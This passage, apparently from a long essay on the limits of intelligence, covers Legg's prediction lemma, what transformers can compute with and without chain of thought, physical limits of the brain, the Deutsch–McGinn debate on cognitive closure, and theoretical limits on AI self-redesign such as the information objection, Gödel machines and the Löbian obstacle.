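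This defence, however, assumes a predictor with unlimited time. By the 50th bit, Legg's short predictor would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. Real predictors have to answer sooner, so the sequences that defeat them can also be produced quickly, in hardly more time than it takes to run the predictor and flip its guesses. Legg notes that the lemma and the theorem still hold for measures of complexity that count time.

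A defeating sequence that is easy to compute could well arise in a contest. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. An opponent who has an exact copy of an AI, sees the same inputs and can run the copy in time will win every round. The AI's best defence is to toss a real coin, so that it loses only half the rounds on average. The lemma is therefore relevant to how a superintelligence might fare against a rival with a copy of it, but it is very little help in judging whether there is any part of nature that a superintelligence could not learn.

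If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the lemma also applies to people, so each of us would have some sequence we could never learn. The lemma gives no reason to think that machines will stop near human level. Legg evidently doesn't think they must, since he co-wrote the report with Genewein and colleagues on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence.

### The best program for a given machine

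Legg's theorem allows more complex programs to learn more, but a machine with a fixed memory can only hold programs up to a certain size. The counting argument that Christiano put to Patel applies to such a machine.

A predictor that reads only the last bit has four possible programs: always guess 0, always guess 1, repeat the last bit, or guess its opposite. On any test, no predictor with this limit can beat the best of these four. The number of possible programs rises to 16 for a predictor that reads the last two bits, 256 for three, and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

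The same holds for a general-purpose computer. If its memory has b bits, it can start in 2ᵇ different states, so the computer can run at most 2ᵇ different programs. On any given measure, at least one of these programs scores highest.

The argument assumes only a fixed machine and a fixed way of scoring, but it does not show how good the best program is or how to find it among so many. Progress in software gives a partial answer. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, ten years of better algorithms reduce the computation by a factor of nearly 60,000. The methods of 2012 were evidently far from the best their hardware allowed, though this does not show that today's are equally far.

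### What a language model can work out in one pass

The limits that apply to all programs, or to all programs for a given machine, are very high. A particular design can have much lower limits. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, is a good example because theorists have worked out a lot about what it can compute.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once and can combine information from different places in the text. The model goes through its layers once for each token it produces. A longer text adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers. If a problem needs a thousand steps, each depending on the one before, a model with 80 layers cannot simply do them in order in one pass.

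Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

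Tracking the order of five cups is a task that may lie outside the class. Each move rearranges the cups in one of 60 ways (the ones that an even number of swaps can produce), and the task is to find their order after n moves. A person would keep track of the current order and update it after each move. A single pass cannot make n updates in a row, so it would need a shortcut. A puzzle in which each move turns a dial has one, because the model can add up all the turns at once. Most theorists believe that the cup puzzle has no such shortcut.

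He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a puzzle that is mathematically the same. Models that wrote down the running result after every move got every answer right on sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing among 60 possibilities.

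He and colleagues also trained models to answer without notes. A model with two layers could follow about the first 8 moves, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Extra layers helped, but for any fixed number of layers there was a length at which the model lost track. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than chance.

A model can fail to learn a solution that it is able to represent. On a variant of the puzzle that does have a shortcut, models without notes reached only 25 percent on the longest sequences, because they had learned just part of the shortcut.

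Large models depend on written steps too. When He et al. replaced the written reasoning of four open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with filler, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a hard limit, since nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems in a single pass, and a model trained to reason in writing may be unusually bad at answering without it.

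### What writing out the steps adds

Each token that a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. A model that writes a thousand tokens has therefore gone through its layers a thousand times, with each pass able to build on the last. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it adds. The main results, with some later refinements, are these:

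| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, such as the cup puzzle |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also at most a fixed power of n |
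| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, but it writes down each of the machine's moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. The transformer needs only one written step for each step of the machine.

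A transformer that cannot track five cups without notes becomes a universal computer when it can take unlimited notes, even though its layers and weights stay the same. Hassabis's reply to LeCun is right about such a machine. Deutsch's point about pencil and paper also holds here, at least for what a machine can compute in principle.

Writing out intermediate steps is one of several ways around the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can tell whether two points in a network are connected if the transformer's number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Running the same layers repeatedly provides this added depth. Making the layers wider instead would probably require an impossible width. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), repeating layers and adding blank tokens can let a transformer solve every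 problem that parallel computers solve efficiently. Writing out steps probably lets it solve even more problems, but this is slow because the model has to produce the steps one at a time.

A scaffold of software around the model can do the same job. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) considers a model that can answer only whether one point in a network links directly to another. A simple outer program keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about the next ones. Together they can find a route through any network, which a single pass of fixed depth probably cannot do. In an experiment on competition mathematics, a small model inside a scaffold that called it 85 times solved 43.6 percent of the problems. The same model, trained on transcripts of those runs but working alone, levelled off near 36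 percent, while a model with more than twice as many parameters closed the gap. Ord may still be right that an AI could not get very far by rewriting only its scaffold, but a scaffold can let a fixed model do things that its layers alone cannot.

These results are only probably true because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length). If the two were equal, the cup puzzle would have a shortcut. That would astonish most theorists, but conjectures of this general kind are less safe than they once seemed. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on when arguing that other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*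 that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

A theorem from November 2026 does not depend on such a conjecture. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can always solve more problems when they are allowed slightly more written steps. Going from about n steps to about n^1.01 is enough. The proof starts from a classic theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Mathematicians prove that theorem by the same method as Legg's lemma, building a problem whose answer differs from the output of every machine that keeps to the time limit. Transformers and ordinary computers can imitate each other with a moderate increase in steps, so a much larger allowance must let transformers solve more problems too. The paper then shows that if a small increase added nothing, the next small increase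 would add nothing either, and so on until even a very large one added nothing, which would contradict the result for large increases.

Therefore, no fixed rule for how many steps a transformer may write is enough for every problem that computers can solve. Real models also have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can take in at once. A model that works alone with a window of, say, 256,000 tokens is again a finite machine, so the counting argument applies to it. A scaffold that stores notes outside the window can get around this limit until it runs out of storage or time.

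## Whether some ideas are beyond human minds but not beyond machines

The human brain is a finite machine, and notes and tools extend what it can do, much as a scaffold extends what a language model can do. But philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether there are ideas that no amount of notes and time would let a human understand. If such ideas exist, a machine with a different design might still understand them.

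### Physical limits of the brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, it makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. In newborns it uses 65 percent. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day finding food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support larger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the calories in food available.

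A still larger brain would need more food, and a baby's head would still have to fit through the birth canal. It would also need much more wiring. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, so keeping each neuron connected to the same share of the others would take 10,000 times as many connections. Large brains instead group their neurons into modules, with few long connections between them. Those long connections seem to be very important. In a study of 29 people, those with the fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory, which holds a few things in mind at once (about seven digits for most people).

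Longer connections also take longer to cross. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while light in a glass fibre travels about two million times as fast. Thicker nerve fibres are faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 percent to its speed. If a brain doubled in length, breadth and height, signals would have twice as far to go, and fibres would have to be four times as wide to deliver them in the same time. Each fibre would then take up 32 times the space in a brain only eight times as large. Real brains are a compromise. In larger ones, signals take longer to arrive and wiring fills more of the volume.

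Making neurons smaller to pack more of them in also makes them noisier. A neuron produces its electrical signals with ion channels, which are proteins that open and close tiny pores in its surface. Heat alone can flip a channel open or shut, so a neuron needs many channels to keep an occasional accidental flip from affecting its signals. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that nerve fibres become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre), because a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six false signals a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would send more than 100 a second.

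Evolution therefore has little to gain from making human neurons larger, faster or smaller. But Laughlin doubts that the brain has a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns instead, as he says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article.

Several of these limits apply only to biology. A data centre is not limited by food or the width of a birth canal, and transistors already work with features of 14 nanometres, less than a tenth of the width at which nerve fibres become too noisy. Engineers can also start again with new materials, while evolution has to modify what already exists. Machines are still limited, though much less tightly, by the time signals take to travel, the space wires take up, and the tendency of very small switches to make more mistakes unless they use more energy.

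A slow or noisy brain might still be able to understand everything, given enough time, so an argument that some ideas are beyond it must rest on something other than speed or noise.

### Problems and mysteries

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. His best-known example is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. Humans can solve this maze easily, but it is a mystery to rats because they cannot form the concept of a prime number.

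Chomsky expects humans to have mysteries of their own, and his argument starts from how children learn language. They learn it quickly from limited evidence, which he explains by an inborn structure that restricts the grammars they consider. This restriction makes human languages easy to learn and some other conceivable languages very hard. If our ability to form scientific theories works the same way, some theories will be easy for us to find and others will be out of reach.

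The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this into a theory of cognitive closure, the condition of a mind whose makeup prevents it from ever forming certain concepts or theories. In 1989 he argued that humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Looking inward shows us our experiences, but not the brain property behind them.
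3. Examining the brain shows us matter arranged in space, but no experiences.
4. Reasoning from what we observe in the brain only leads to more concepts of the same physical kind.
5. So we have no way to form the concept we would need, although nothing about the property is supernatural and another kind of mind might understand it.

The fourth step is the weakest. Physicists have developed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that came from neither the senses nor introspection, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts people can reach by reasoning. McGinn can reply that curved spacetime is still a physical concept, but the argument then depends on a claim about all possible future theories, which nobody is in a good position to make.

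McGinn's 2025 essay *Limits of Intelligence* discusses a second example, inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. We can learn everything about a bat's brain, but perhaps not what it is like to be a bat, because a mind can understand an experience only if it has had similar ones. If so, no amount of clever thinking would help, though McGinn allows that giving a person the experience of echolocation would.

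McGinn also argues in the essay that intelligence has an upper limit because reality is itself limited. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks nobody could be vastly better than an ordinary player, and he speculates that humans are already about nine tenths of the way to the top. He thinks some explanations are closed to us, but also that no other intelligence could surpass us as far as we surpass an amoeba. These views are compatible if only a few explanations are closed to us. The comparison with checkers is unconvincing because reality may be more like chess, where programs kept improving long after people knew all the rules.

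### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch thinks there are no mysteries in Chomsky's sense. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory in our hardware, and he rejects the idea that our software makes us inherently unable to comprehend some concepts.

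The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch replies in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if Rees means we lack something no automation could supply, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world cannot be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

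This reply seems insufficient, because Rees claims that some things have explanations that our brains can't take in. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. To answer Rees, Deutsch must also claim that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand any explanation.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason to believe in such a threshold. He doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, and he draws an analogy with computers. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, while a Turing machine can. As far as anyone knows, no machine that could be built can solve problems that a Turing machine cannot. Beyond that point, computers differ only in speed and memory.

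This supports a real difference between humans and dogs. A person can follow any list of simple instructions, including instructions for simulating a computer, and nobody has trained a dog to do that. But this ability marks a threshold in computing, and Deutsch's claim is about explaining. A reader in the forum discussion pointed out that we can't directly check his claim, because we couldn't think of an example of something humans can't think of.

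One of Deutsch's own examples also casts doubt on the step from computing to explaining. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. On this account, apes have adequate hardware but do not understand quantum theory, because they lack the right program. Universal hardware is therefore not enough for universal understanding. If a superintelligence's program differed from ours as ours differs from an ape's, we might need equally intricate changes to understand it. Deutsch would answer that the human program is already universal, but he has no proof.

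Patel challenged the claim by pointing to differences among humans. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain defects. He argued that the others lack knowledge and a culture that makes them want it, just as a person may never learn Mandarin although nothing in the brain prevents it. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of the twins might lead people to treat them alike, and added that a genetic difference in software would not have to be permanent.

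The twin evidence counts against the idea that culture explains most differences in test scores. It counts less against universality, because timed tests partly measure speed, and someone who learns ten times more slowly might still come to understand the same ideas. But many people never master quantum computing, and we can't tell from this whether they were unable to or only needed more time and better teaching.

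### An AI run with pencil and paper

J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, considers the most extreme case of making up for a lack of speed with patience. If an AI is an ordinary computer program, a person can run it with pencil and paper by looking up each instruction, carrying it out and writing down the result. With enough time and paper, the person would produce every answer the AI would.

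Hall guesses that this would be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times slower than a computer. One second of the AI's thought would then take about 32 million years. If all eight billion people alive shared the work perfectly, it would still take about a day and a half.

The exact figure depends on how many operations a second of thought requires. Commenters on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on the forum LessWrong, offer two rough figures for the human brain: 38 quadrillion operations a second, the lowest estimate one of them had seen, and a ceiling of 10¹⁸ from another. At one operation a second, without sleep, the person with the pencil would need:

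| Operations in one second of thought | Time needed by hand |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million years |
| 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 billion years |
| 10¹⁸ | 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe |

Language models are no easier to run by hand. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, so a person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to get the first word of its answer. At 3,000 numbers a page, the parameters would fill 33 million pages.

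Hall uses the same case to show that better software cannot make an AI infinitely efficient. If an AI could keep rewriting its program to run faster without limit, a person working at a fixed speed could eventually run a superintelligence in real time by shuffling cards. That is clearly impossible, so there must be a maximum amount of intelligence per operation. The argument doesn't show how close any existing program is to that maximum.

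Deutsch doesn't need anyone to use a pencil, since he expects people to use the same fast computers as the AI. Aaronson's example is also much milder than Hall's. He imagines a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than we do, and says we could still understand the history it made, but only by playing it in "extreme slow motion". A day of its thought would take a person 27 years to follow. Being able to understand each step eventually would be very little help to anyone trying to negotiate with such a mind or supervise it.

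Aaronson also guessed in the same post that human-level AI would take many centuries or millennia. He has evidently changed his mind, since he titled a later post about an AI's mathematical discovery "Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance" (Aaronson, 2026). His argument from universality doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. He also doesn't think the argument makes superintelligence an empty idea. In a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Aaronson gave a qualified yes when asked whether the concept is coherent, while Pinker said no.

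### Running a program and understanding it

The person with the pencil can produce the AI's answers but may not understand them. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese Room thought experiment. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. The replies are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. The person doesn't understand on either account, so we can compare humans with a superintelligence without settling this dispute. A reader in the forum discussion applied the same point to Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. The pencil helped because Einstein could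 take the important results back into his head and reason further with them.

Universality in computing therefore does not show that humans could understand everything a superintelligence understands. The person in Hall's example can carry out each step, but each step is something like adding two numbers. Understanding the computation would require seeing why the steps produce their result, and that explanation might be too large for a human mind.

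AI mathematics provides some evidence about how often this happens. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's checker confirmed it the next day, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too much for any human to digest. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. But its length may overstate how much there is to understand, because a proof in Lean has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

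Other AI proofs have varied in how hard they are for humans to understand. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* calls the central insight elegant, although humans had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. Campante's *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* mentions that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, remarked on how hard it is to understand an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

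So far this looks more like Aaronson's slow motion than cognitive closure. Machines find results faster than people can absorb them, but people do absorb some of them with effort. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because today's models learned mathematics largely from human writing and may use largely human concepts.

An idea could also be out of reach because its shortest explanation is too long. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If an explanation were longer than that and could not be split into parts that people could understand separately, no unaided human would grasp it, even if every sentence was easy. Deutsch would count this as a limit of speed and memory, and McGinn need not count it as closure, but in either case people could not understand the idea unaided.

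### How wide the gap could be

If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence would be something like a very large number of very fast people. It could in principle explain any of its ideas to us, and we could keep up by adding the same hardware to our own minds. Universality alone does not show that there is less to worry about, though some readers conclude that it does. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* credits Deutsch's work with persuading its author that the standard case for AI risk is mistaken at a deep level. But a rival that gets 27 years of thinking done each day has an enormous advantage even if none of its thoughts are beyond us, and digital minds would have other advantages, such as being easy to copy.

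If Chomsky and McGinn are right that some explanations are closed to us, thinking faster will not be enough for us to follow everything a superintelligence does. It might discover how brains produce consciousness and build a device that detects consciousness. We could check the device on ourselves and find it useful, but we would have to trust its readings for an octopus or another AI. Similarly, a vaccine protects a dog even though the dog could not understand any explanation of how the vaccine works.

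The two sides disagree less about people who can change their brains. Deutsch argues that someone born without the part of the brain needed to feel love would be able to feel it with an artificial replacement. McGinn says something similar about echolocation. Both allow that a mind can lack something that thinking alone would not supply, and that changing its hardware could help. Deutsch counts the changed person as still human, so he sees no permanent limit on humans. The limit would remain for someone who keeps an ordinary brain.

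A problem that is closed to humans is also not necessarily closed to every mind, just as humans can solve a prime-number maze that rats cannot. But a particular machine might still be unable to understand the things we can't. If McGinn is right that a mind can understand an experience only by having similar ones, a machine without experiences would understand less about consciousness than we do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and the problems closed to it might be just as unlike those closed to us. If so, a superintelligence would be able to explain things no human can understand but would fail to understand some things that are obvious to us.

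It would be very hard to find out which view is right by waiting. Deutsch's view predicts that people will eventually understand every explanation a machine produces, given enough time and help, while McGinn's predicts that they will never understand some of them. But a century of failing to understand an explanation would look the same whether it was beyond human minds or just very difficult.

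## What an AI can gain by redesigning itself

Deutsch and McGinn both allow that a mind could escape some of its limits by changing its hardware. People can change their brains very little, but an AI is a set of files running on computers, and it could in principle change nearly every part of itself:

| What can change | In a human | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Genes change over many generations | Anyone with access can edit the code and restart the program the same day |
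| Weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned | Connections between neurons change slowly with practice | Training changes all of them, and any other copy can load the result |
| Working memory | About seven digits | Several books, taken in within seconds |
| Number of copies | One | As many as the available computers can run, all with the same memories |
| Hardware | One brain for life | The program can move to a faster computer, or stop for years and resume |

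Genewein and colleagues point out that these advantages grow as computers improve. Copies can also pool what they learn more directly than human apprentices, who have to explain things to one another in words. If a thousand copies of an AI work on different tasks, a company can average the changes that training would make to each copy's weights and apply the average to all of them.

### Design, data and cooperation

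An AI can have access to all these parts without knowing which changes would help. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AIs could build better AIs, and each has a counterpart in human history.

An AI can redesign itself by improving the code, training methods or chips of its successors. The human counterpart is genetic evolution, which is so slow that culture has improved human abilities far more in recent history. Redesign could matter more for AI than genetic evolution does for humans, because an AI can edit its code in minutes.

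On the data route, an AI produces something that saves later AIs some thinking, as textbooks and tools do for people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go this way, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them and usually found better ones. Training then made the network imitate the search's choices, so the next search started from better suggestions. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without any change to its design.

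When AIs cooperate, they divide up the work, and the time they save lets them specialise further. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. Today's groups of AIs often consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, so they specialise only superficially and gain mostly from working in parallel.

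### Many copies of one mind

Copying might produce a superintelligence even if no single AI ever became much more intelligent than a person. The yardstick of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years amounts to 300,000 years of work if there are 30,000 experts. A million human-level AIs, each ten times as fast as a person, would do that much in 11 days if they could divide the work perfectly. If every step depended on the one before, the extra copies wouldn't help, but the AIs' speed would still cut ten years to one.

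Most real work falls between these extremes. Genewein and colleagues expect AIs to coordinate better than people in some ways. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee instead of relying on layers of managers. But human groups benefit from members who know different things, and nobody knows how far copies of a single model can match this. Identical copies may share blind spots, so a million of them could all miss the same mistake.

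### The information objection

A mathematical argument seems to show that redesign can never take an AI far beyond its starting point. The argument starts with an AI that gets no outside input and uses no random numbers, so its program determines everything it will ever do.

1. After t steps, the computer's memory contains the AI's latest version.
2. Anyone could reproduce that version by running the original program for t steps and stopping.
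3. So the latest version's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the original program's, plus the bits needed to write down t, plus a constant c for the instruction to run and stop.
4. With a code that Legg uses, which lets a computer tell where the number ends, writing down t takes about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits.

In symbols:

K(version after t steps) ≤ K(original) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c

A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 32,000 years for 10³⁰ steps. For t = 10³⁰, log₂ t is 99.7 and the double-logarithm term adds 13.3. These steps therefore add at most about 113 bits, roughly the information in 24 random letters, plus the constant.

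*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a similar proof by Matt Mahoney, based on the number of rewrites instead of steps. With the same code for writing numbers, a trillion rewrites add about 50 bits. Yampolskiy takes the proof to imply that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The objection relies on Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of nearly n bits. Suppose a closed AI starts with a complexity of one billion bits, and the constants total a few hundred bits. After 10³⁰ steps of redesigning itself, it still cannot learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000,001,000 bits.

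### Skill without added information

The bound is correct, but complexity is a poor measure of ability. The rules of the game and AlphaZero's training algorithm make up a short program. Running that program produces the trained network, so the network's complexity is hardly greater than the program's, even though the network takes up megabytes. AlphaZero's complexity therefore barely increased during training, while its play improved from nearly random moves to a level no human can beat.

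*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to the standard theories of information, which ignore how much computing an observer can do. An observer with unlimited computing power could repeat AlphaZero's training in an instant, so it would gain nothing from the finished network, which saves any other observer thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

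Yampolskiy also sketches a shorter argument against self-improvement. If an AI cannot solve some problem but rewrites itself until it can, the rewriting was part of its method, so it could solve the problem all along. In that sense, AlphaZero could beat the world champion before it had played a single game, even though it still had to train first.

Not every long computation produces something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so it takes only eight bits to specify one. The researchers applied three of the rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

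- Rule 15 produced a simple pattern. The models learned it quickly and then had nothing more to learn.
- Rule 30 scrambled the row so thoroughly that the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produced a mixture of disorder and regular structure. The models kept improving as they got more computation.

An AI that trains on its own output therefore needs to generate data like rule 54's, with structure it hasn't yet learned but can learn.

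Complexity can also rise without any gain in skill. An AI that stores the results of a million coin tosses adds about a million bits to its complexity and learns nothing useful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses random bits in *Complexity and Intelligence* to point out a gap in the information objection. A powerful predictor must be complex, but most complex programs are far less powerful than their complexity would allow. An AI with a billion bits of complexity could improve enormously before the bound limited it.

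Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. This universe has a complexity of about 400 bits, far less than one human brain, but its inhabitants would be much better at mathematics than any of us. Yudkowsky accepts that the bound rules out some feats even for them, such as working out how long a Turing machine with 100 internal states can run before stopping, if it stops at all.

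### Learning from outside

Real AIs receive data from outside, so they aren't closed. The bound for such an AI is the complexity of its original program, plus the data, plus the bits for t, so it rises as the AI observes more. A single megabyte of new data contains eight million bits, about 70,000 times as many as 10³⁰ steps of thinking can add.

An AI can learn some facts only by observation. If a coin lands in another room, an AI that can't observe it can't work out which side is up, and neither can a more intelligent successor. Yudkowsky doubts that observation is needed in this way for mathematics, because an AI with unlimited memory and no outside input could imagine every possible observation and its own reaction to each. But real machines have limited memory, and reading a proof takes far less work than searching for it among all possible proofs.

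The information objection therefore sets a firm limit on an AI that only thinks, and the limit is probably very high. An AI that can also read, run experiments and talk to people would almost certainly reach a different limit first.

### The Gödel machine

An AI that rewrites itself might make itself worse. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that avoids this by rewriting itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. It works like this:

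1. The program starts with an ordinary method for dealing with its environment, and a second part that searches for proofs.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment and how to score success.
3. The search part generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will lead to more success than leaving the program as it is.
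4. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

The comparison in the third step accounts for better rewrites the machine may find later if it leaves itself as it is and keeps searching. To accept a 5 percent gain today, the machine must prove that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's search method.

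The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Suppose a rewrite would save time by skipping a check for even numbers above 2 that are not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, skipping the check does no harm, but the machine must keep the check until it has a proof. A real machine must also find its proofs with limited time and memory. And since it reasons from axioms, a false axiom about the environment could lead it to "prove" that a harmful change is useful.

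Schmidhuber replies that if an improvement has no proof, humans can't do much with it either. This seems hasty, because engineers often adopt unproven improvements after testing them. Proof is still useful for small, critical parts of a program, where an AI could use it to check that a repair introduces no new faults.

### Trusting a successor

Relying on proof creates a further problem when an AI wants to build a successor that will make its own decisions. Suppose the AI and its successor each act only if they can prove, from the same axioms, that an action is safe. Before building the successor, the AI has to establish that whatever the successor proves will be true. It can't do this, and *tiling agents*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, calls the problem the Löbian obstacle.

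The name comes from Martin Löb, who proved in 1955 that if a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) infers that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. For example, a system that trusted all its own proofs would accept "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can trust all its own proofs, or all the proofs of a successor with the same axioms.

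An AI considering a change to its own code has the same difficulty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the AI cannot even vouch for the reasoning it used before the change. The paper suggests letting the new version prove theorems but not act on them, or restricting which parts of its code the AI may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes weaker rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief, from which Löb's theorem does not follow.

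Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the demand for proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one version to the next. People already trust arithmetic in much the same way. Nobody can prove from its axioms that those axioms will never lead to a contradiction, but they never have led to one, and almost everyone relies on them.

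The Löbian obstacle therefore rules out certainty about a successor, but an AI may not need certainty to improve. But small risks can add up over many generations. If each redesign has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, a thousand redesigns have a 63 percent chance of introducing at least one. Yampolskiy warns that bugs that look harmless may accumulate until they damage the system or its judgement of later versions.

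### Experiments with self-improving systems

Recent systems rely on testing instead of proof. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it had slightly improved the process that produces its own successors.

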